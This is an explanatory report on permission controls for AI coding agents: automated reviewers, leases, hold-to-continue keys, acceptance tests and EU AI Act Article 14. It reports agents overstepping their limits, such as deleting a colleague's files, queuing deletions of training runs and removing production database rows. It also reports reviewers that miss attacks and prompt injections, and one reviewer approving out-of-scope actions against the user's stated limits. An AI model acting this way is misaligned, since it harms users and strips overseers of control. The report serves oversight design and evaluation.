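The group with its own rules blocked the least. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them during the day, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran because of an "allow" rule.

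It is less clear why they said yes more often than the people who were asked about everything. The wariest may have chosen "never", leaving the remaining prompts to more trusting people. That can't be the whole explanation, because even counting the automatic blocks, 60% of the group's overreaching actions ran, compared with 40% in the group that approved by hand. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this.

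The researcher later recruited extra participants for the rules group alone, which weakens the random assignment. But among the first 94 participants, the gap between that group and the group approving by hand was slightly larger. The difference between the rules group and the group with a model reviewer is less certain because it wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The participants had nothing real at stake.

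Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never" for actions that read private information, though every such action turned out to be overreach and "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything legitimate. "Ask" was still a reasonable choice for someone who couldn't know in advance which actions would come up that day. A rule gives consent in advance only if it decides whether an action is allowed, and most people seem reluctant to decide that for a whole category of actions they haven't seen.

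### How an automatic reviewer decides

An automatic reviewer checks actions as they come up, so nobody has to foresee them. Suppose a developer tells Claude Code to clean up old branches (unused copies of a project's code), and the agent proposes to delete a dozen from the server she shares with her colleagues.

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the harness first checks her rules. In auto mode it ignores allow rules as broad as the one for Python, since such rules would let commands skip the review. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, but sends nearly everything else to the reviewer, including the command to delete the branches.

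The reviewer receives what the developer wrote, the project's file of standing instructions, and most of the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so they can't bias the reviewer toward approval, and it removes the text that tools return because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. As a result, if the agent cancels job 123, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked up that number or invented it.

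The review has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a second, slower stage, where the model reasons before deciding. When Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 of its employees' tool calls, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

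The reviewer should block the deletion, because the developer may have meant only the branches on her own computer. It also blocks mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to live systems and sending sensitive data to outsiders by default. The developer can lift most blocks by naming the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the particular branch. Her approval then covers only that one action, unless she says it should continue to apply.

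She can also set limits in conversation, for instance by writing "don't push". The reviewer looks for these limits in the conversation at every check, so, unlike a deny rule, they can disappear when the harness shortens a long session, as Summer Yue's instruction did.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the person for approval. If the reviewer gives no verdict, the harness refuses the action.

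Codex's reviewer checks only actions that would take the agent outside its sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer can read what the tools returned and look things up. If the user overrules a refusal, her approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may refuse again. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how rarely the agent has to ask the user. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

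Sending a decision to a person helps only if that person decides well. In the simulated-day experiment, the model reviewer sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

### Whether reviewers prevent harm

The strongest argument for an automatic reviewer is that it doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did. It should also be compared with current practice, in which a quarter of Claude Code sessions had no approval prompts. Inside Anthropic, the reviewer stopped an agent that was trying to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress.

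Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

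These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the safety systems flag sessions in each mode. Suppose they flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because agents in auto mode attempt more. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode would lose its advantage. The flagging rates could just as well favor auto mode, but Anthropic doesn't give them. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their habits and work. Among flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm was less common with the reviewer, which fits the tester study but doesn't prove that the reviewer was the cause.

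In a more controlled test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The second test included some attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Among these, the stronger reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of the ones the earlier version had caught. The attacks were built to find the reviewer's weaknesses, so 7% isn't an estimate of how much it misses in ordinary work.

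In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the models ran without a reviewer, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8% of attempts succeeded under Codex's reviewer and 19% succeeded with full access.

### What a reviewer doesn't know

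All these tests used actions that almost nobody would want. Reviewing is harder when an action is wrong only because of what the particular user meant. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code (a coding agent with a similar reviewer) on 128 deliberately vague tasks. One task was to remove old experiment files. According to the benchmark's answer key, the agent was allowed to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't specify this. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files too, and the reviewer approved this.

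Across the tasks, the reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Stronger models and more information about the files didn't reliably help. This is because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that wasn't in the user's request or in anything the agent's tools had returned.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request to specify which objects the agent could change, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

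| | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With the limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With the limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The first column differs from the earlier figures because the reviewers don't always give the same answer twice. An ordinary user would probably get a smaller improvement, since the added sentences came from the answer key and left nothing out. When the agents restarted the tasks with the same sentences, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. A user may therefore get more from a minute spent stating her limits at the start than from one spent answering prompts later.

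Even when the user had stated a limit, the reviewer sometimes approved actions beyond it. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized but still approved 16 of those 76, nearly always on the grounds that they were small or reversible. This overrides what the user said she wanted, though it may be a sensible policy.

Anthropic introduced auto mode as making "permission decisions on your behalf". That description is fair when the reviewer blocks the agent from leaking passwords or wiping a database, because nearly every user wants those actions blocked. It is less fair when the right answer depends on whose files the user meant, or on whether she has changed her mind since writing the request, because the reviewer has only her earlier words as evidence. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly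 treated something the user had said as authorizing the action. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes doesn't authorize overwriting the shared history of the code.

A person at the prompt would know what she meant, but that would help only if the prompt showed whose files they were and she read it. Nobody has tested people on the same vague tasks, so we don't know how often they would do better than the automated reviewer. The reviewer is very likely safer for someone who clicks yes by habit, but Anthropic calls the change "arguably a regression" for someone who reads carefully.

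### Which products start with a reviewer

By late November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code started in auto mode by default on every plan, if the user had a recent version. Scripted runs still started in Manual mode, as did sessions in organizations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

Cursor made automatic review its recommended default on 29 May 2026, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. A week earlier it had stopped offering new users the "Ask Every Time" mode, though they can get the same behavior by leaving their list of allowed actions empty. Cursor's cloud agents, which work on their own machines, never ask for approval.

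OpenAI has kept the person as the usual reviewer. The Chinese edition of its permissions guide, *权限*, recommends starting with requests for approval. Desktop app users who want automatic review have to enable it in the settings and then select it.

VS Code's own agent also asked for approval by default in May, according to Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*. VS Code now offers a level called "Assisted permissions", in which a model judges the agent's tool calls and the user has to confirm any that the model doesn't approve (Microsoft, *Manage approvals and permissions*). In the Autopilot mode that GitHub (2026) described in April, by contrast, agents "approve their own actions". Unless a second model checks the agent's proposals, the agent's approval adds nothing to its decision to act.

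Defaults matter for consent because many people never change them. When auto mode first becomes a user's starting mode in the terminal, Claude Code shows a notice once, at the top of the session. A user who reads it and continues has delegated her approvals to a second model, but one who misses it has hardly agreed to that just by choosing to use Claude Code.

### Whether software may renew a lease

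A designer might want to add a ten-minute lease to auto mode and let the reviewer renew it whenever the user doesn't respond.

Such a renewal would prove that certain checks had passed at that moment, such as whether the agent was within its budget, but not that the user was there or still wanted the work done. Logging it as her assent would repeat the error of the alerter at Hoxie.

Automatic renewals also lengthen the time the agent can run without her:

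longest time since the person's last assent = renewal interval × (automatic renewals allowed + 1)

A ten-minute lease that renews automatically five times lasts an hour, and the designer should treat it as a one-hour lease when judging what the person has consented to. If automatic renewals are unlimited, the lease amounts to a single approval with no end date.

Letting software refuse a renewal is much safer than letting it grant one. If the agent can pause in a safe state, a mistaken refusal only causes a delay, so the software can stop the agent without knowing what the user wants. A harness could therefore require two leases, one that software renews after checking the agent's behavior and one that only the person can renew. The agent would stop when either ran out.

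Claude Code already treats silence as a refusal in one situation. If the agent tries to delete something as important as the user's home folder, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. Pressing any key stops the countdown. If nobody answers, the harness refuses the deletion and the agent continues with other work. After three unanswered prompts, the harness refuses further deletions of this kind without asking, until the user sends a new message.

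## Choosing, combining and testing the controls for one agent

Suppose a firm that services heating boilers uses an agent to maintain its database of 20,000 customers. The agent corrects contact details, emails customers when their yearly service is due, and sends a repair contractor the addresses the contractor needs. The office manager supervises the agent alongside her other work. The numbers in this example are invented, but a designer can follow the same steps with measured ones.

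### Six actions

The agent reads about ten records a minute. Reading changes nothing, so the harness allows it without approval. This is safe only because the harness also controls every way data can leave the firm. If the agent could post to any website, the designer would have to restrict what it reads.

The agent corrects about one record a minute and can safely stop after any of them. The database keeps the old values for 30 days. A lease suits this job because the manager is usually in the building but not watching. She needs a minute to restore a record and accepts 20 minutes of repairs if the agent goes wrong while she is out, so each lease covers 20 corrections. If the agent makes fewer than 20 in 30 minutes, the lease ends then. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, a 2026 proposal for such leases, also limits them by the number of protected actions rather than by clock time.

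Twenty corrections is a fairly long run by current standards. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed systems and found that 68% ran at most ten steps before intervention (cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). The longer run is acceptable here because the manager can undo every correction.

The agent sends 600 service reminders in a run, one every two seconds. Nobody can recall a sent email, but the commit points are spread over 20 minutes, so the manager holds down a key to keep the run going. She has to release it and press it again every two minutes, in case she has fallen asleep with her hand on it.

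Once a quarter, the agent moves the whole database to a new layout, which takes eight minutes. If it stopped halfway, no program could read all the records, so it can stop safely only before the move starts or after it ends. Hold-to-continue would be hazardous here because the manager might release the key midway, so she approves the exact change beforehand instead. If she asks for a stop during the move, the harness finishes it or restores the old layout. British train drivers follow a similar rule when a passenger pulls the alarm. RSSB's *Preparation and movement of trains* (2026) requires them to avoid stopping in a tunnel or on a viaduct if possible, but to stop immediately if they have reason to believe the train is in danger. The agent likewise needs an emergency control that cuts its access at once, even if that leaves the move half finished.

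The agent sends the contractor's file in a second, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking access can't recall information that has already reached someone. Sending the file therefore also needs an exact approval.

The harness blocks the agent from deleting backups, and the agent's password doesn't permit it either. Requiring exact approval wouldn't be enough, because the firm could lose its data through one careless approval. The block adds little work, since a person can delete old backups by hand in a few minutes a month.

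The table's numbers are illustrative. The last column counts prompts in an hour when the agent does that kind of work.

| Action | Speed | Can anyone undo it? | Safe state | Is a person present? | Control and interval | Prompts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read records | 10 a minute | Nothing to undo | Any time | Not needed | None | 0 |
| Correct contact details | 1 a minute | Yes, for 30 days | After each record | Nearby, on other work | Lease of 20 corrections or 30 minutes | 3 |
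| Send reminders | 30 a minute | No | After each message | Yes, for 20 minutes | Approval of list and text, then a hold with a fresh press every 2 minutes | 1 approval, 10 presses |
| Move to a new layout | 8 minutes | Only from a backup | Beginning or end | At the start | Exact approval, used once within 10 minutes | 1 |
| Send the contractor's file | 1 second | No | Only before sending | Yes | Exact approval, used once within 10 minutes | 1 |
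| Delete backups | Seconds | No | Only before deleting | Makes no difference | Refusal | 0 |

The rows depend on one another. The manager can correct a wrong email address in the database, but can't take back a reminder already sent to a stranger with a customer's name and address in it. The approval card for the mailing should therefore list every address the agent has changed since the last mailing. The layout change can be reversed only while the backups exist, which is another reason to deny the agent access to them.

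### One afternoon under the combined design

At two o'clock the manager reads the agent's plan to correct 40 records, send 600 reminders and prepare a file for the contractor. She adds that the agent may change only the records of customers whose emails have bounced. Her approval starts the first lease but doesn't permit the agent to send the reminders or prepare the file.

After 20 corrections, the harness shows her the changes and prompts her to renew. If she is out, the agent can still read records and draft the reminders, but it can't change anything. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose the same kind of fallback in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. Their agent starts with a small baseline of permissions, can acquire more within limits the owner sets, and returns to the baseline when a lease expires, its budget runs out or the agent gives the permission back.

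When the corrections are done, she approves the mailing list and the text, and the harness ties her approval to both. She then holds the key for 20 minutes and reads the first replies as they arrive. Finally, she approves the contractor's file, and the harness checks that approval again at the commit point.

In an hour, she therefore reads four questions (the plan, one renewal, the mailing and the file) and presses the key ten times. If the plan takes her five minutes and each of the other questions about half a minute, she spends about 27 minutes on the agent, including 20 holding the key. If she had to approve every correction, reminder and file separately, she would face 641 questions. These would take almost three hours at 16.3 seconds each, the time Hossain and colleagues' volunteers needed for a short description. *Oversight Has a Capacity* similarly treats a reviewer's attention as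 a budget, and contrasts a guard that sends the reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred.

If the agent splits the corrections among three other agents and each receives a lease of 20, they can make 60 corrections between renewals, though each stays within its limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, which buy one each. The paper's solution is to reserve part of the shared quantity before each purchase, checking and reserving in one indivisible step. Time limits need a similar rule. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a permission that one agent passes to another can't outlast the original, and long-lasting permissions consist of a series of logged renewals.

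### What goes wrong without each part

If the manager had skipped the plan and only renewed leases, she would have seen 20 plausible corrections at a time, with nothing to show that the agent was working through the wrong list of customers.

If she had approved the plan with no lease, the agent could have continued after she went home, and her approval would also have covered later steps that no longer suited the situation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a call that is valid as the first step of a task can be invalid as the fiftieth. It adds that asking too often leads people to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions. That is a reason to renew the lease every 20 corrections rather than every two.

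The file for the contractor didn't exist when she read the plan, so by approving the plan she could only have agreed to the agent sending one. The agent might then have included every customer's bank details. With the separate approval, she sees which columns are in the file before the agent sends it.

Approving the text first lets her look for errors before any reminders go out. If she misses one, such as an out-of-service phone number, she can release the hold to stop the rest of the 600 from being sent.

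The refusal for backups protects the firm when all the other controls fail. Without it, an agent that damaged the records could also delete the backups needed to repair them, as happened at PocketOS when one call deleted both.

### Acceptance tests

Before the firm uses the agent, someone should test the controls on a copy of the database, with a mail server that records messages instead of delivering them. The pass marks below follow from the intervals in the selection table, and another agent would need different marks.

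| Test | What the tester does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Release the control | Lets go of the key at 300 random moments during mailings | At most one more message leaves each time |
| Cut the connection | Turns off the network 20 times during a mailing and 20 times during a lease | The mailing stops within a second and stays stopped until a fresh press; the lease never allows a 21st correction |
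| Leave the desk | Walks away just after renewing, then separately rests a limp hand on the key | At most 20 corrections; at most 60 messages |
| Withdraw an approval | Withdraws permission for the contractor's file at 100 moments, as close as possible to the commit point | Either nothing leaves, or the harness reports that the file had already gone |
| Plant a dangerous request | In each of 20 trials, shows a reviewer a request to send out all customers' bank details, after at least 50 ordinary questions | Reviewers refuse at least 19 and approve at least 95% of the ordinary requests |
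| Imitate a person | Produces key presses, clicks, email replies and automatic approvals from every program and account the agent can use | None of them starts, continues or renews anything |

The release test runs 300 trials. If one release in a hundred fails, there is about a 5% chance that none of the trials will show a failure. At ten seconds each, the trials take 50 minutes. The tester needs a small mechanical finger to press and release the key, because a harness that passes the last test ignores simulated key presses.

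The withdrawal test has two acceptable results because no harness can recall a file after sending it. The harness must never confirm the withdrawal and then send the file, because the manager would not know to warn her customers.

In the test with planted requests, "late" means after many questions, whatever the time of day. At four questions an hour, the manager reaches her fiftieth after about 12 hours of the agent's work, probably in the second or third week if it works one hour each afternoon. The planted requests should therefore go to people who have already had that much ordinary use. Reviewers who pass by refusing 19 of 20 planted requests may have a true refusal rate as low as 75%, allowing for chance, so a pass would not justify moving backups from refusal to approval. If reviewers fail, the designer should first cut the number of questions or add an automatic reviewer before them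 that can refuse requests but not approve them.

The last test can also exclude some disabled users, because voice control and some other aids work by generating key presses, which the harness would ignore. A user who relies on these aids needs another way to answer, one the agent can't reach, such as a separate device.

### How railways test alerters in service

A control that passes its tests before launch can fail later, so US railroads test a locomotive's alerter before it leaves each initial terminal or takes the lead in a group of locomotives. Under the alerter rule published on FindLaw, the crew lets the timer run out until the brakes apply. The Federal Railroad Administration says this lets the crew know the alerter works each time a locomotive takes the lead. The test checks what happens when nobody responds, which the inspections before the Waterfall rail accident did not do.

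The Code of Federal Regulations requires at least three automatic resets to work in daily service and all of them to work at the periodic inspection. This inspection is due every 92 days, or every 184 days on locomotives with computer controls that diagnose their own faults.

Remote-controlled locomotives are an even closer model, because the operator stands on the ground with a portable control unit. The rule for them, 49 CFR 229.15, which FindLaw also reproduces, combines several of the controls in the boiler firm's design:

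- The locomotive responds only to the units assigned to it, and the operator needs at least two separate actions to start it moving.
- If the signal stops for a set time of at most five seconds, the brakes apply and the engine stops pulling.
- The operator has to reset an alertness timer at least every 60 seconds.
- If the unit tilts too far, as it would if the operator fell, the emergency brakes apply. An operator who has to bend down can switch this off, but it comes back on within 60 seconds unless the operator switches it off again.

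The railroad tests the unit's safety features, including the tilt switch and the timer, whenever someone links it to a locomotive and at the start of every shift. If any of these features is defective, the unit can't stay in use.

The boiler firm could do the same each morning with a made-up customer in the real database. The harness lets a short lease run out and confirms that the next correction fails. Then the manager releases the key during a mailing to the firm's own address. The checks take a minute or two. If either fails, the agent may only read until someone repairs the control. Using the real system matters because the fault may be in its settings, which a test copy might not share.

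The firm should repeat all six acceptance tests when it changes the harness or the mail service, and review the intervals when it changes the model. A new model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much supervision it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

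### Signs that a reviewer has stopped reviewing

The morning checks would not reveal that the manager has begun to approve everything she sees. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem oversight saturation and warns that it can be present long before any failure gets through.

Mitchell and colleagues list several signs that a firm could look for in its logs:

- Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex.
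- The reviewer disagrees with the agent less and less.
- She no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. At the boiler firm, she might stop opening the contractor's file before approving it.
- She misses errors that someone has planted.

Most of these signs have innocent explanations. The manager may be faster because she knows the work, and may disagree less because the agent has improved. A planted error is a better test of whether she is still checking carefully, since a reviewer who is merely quick should still catch it.

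People disagree about whether to plant errors in live work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing one could lead to a break for the reviewer, a change of reviewer or retraining. Spain's AI supervisory agency proposes a similar "forced error" mode in its guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025), but would allow it only in test environments, because a planted error in live work could lead to a real one. The harness can avoid most of that risk by planting only the text of a request, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and discarding the manager's answer. It should also tell her immediately afterward that the request was planted, or she might phone the contractor about a file that doesn't exist.

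Mitchell and colleagues point out that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge performance. The data is also subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve it. If the firm rewarded long reviews, the manager could leave the card open without reading it. It would be better to use the figures to change the agent's schedule or the number of questions. The firm should also avoid giving her a target for reminders sent, because Mitchell and colleagues advise against having people review work when they benefit from approving it.

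### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The boiler firm's agent probably isn't high-risk, since it corrects contact details and sends reminders. That could change if the firm had it decide which customers may pay in installments. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include evaluating people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud.

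The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
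- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the amending law published on EUR-Lex in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. A system on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterward, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The law firm Orrick notes in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that the amendment also moved machinery to a separate part of Annex I, so fewer AI Act duties apply to it. The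 Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Neither design alone would be likely to satisfy Article 14. An approval lets the manager reject an action, but she cannot interrupt the mailing once she has approved it. A hold lets her interrupt it, but the agent halts in a safe state only if the designer has built each tool to allow that. A hold also does not help her interpret a file or reverse a correction, and she cannot let go in time to stop an action that takes only a second. The words "appropriate and proportionate" may allow an approval alone for an action such as sending the contractor's file, where stopping could not help. For an agent that does all six kinds of work, it seems much safer to read the article as requiring the combined design.

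The article doesn't require a system to stop when its supervisor goes silent, and a stop button is enough to satisfy its clause on stopping. A firm might therefore comply with that clause and still leave its agent unsupervised, though it would then struggle to show that anyone was overseeing the agent effectively.

AESIA's guide, which isn't binding and predates the amendment, is stricter about approvals. It usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many, and it requires a way to deactivate the system immediately, whatever its level of autonomy. At 641 consequential actions an hour, following the first recommendation would probably lead people to approve actions automatically, which Article 14 is meant to guard against. Immediate deactivation can also conflict with the safe state, for instance when the agent is halfway through changing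 a database's layout. A European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still in development when AESIA revised the guide in December 2025.
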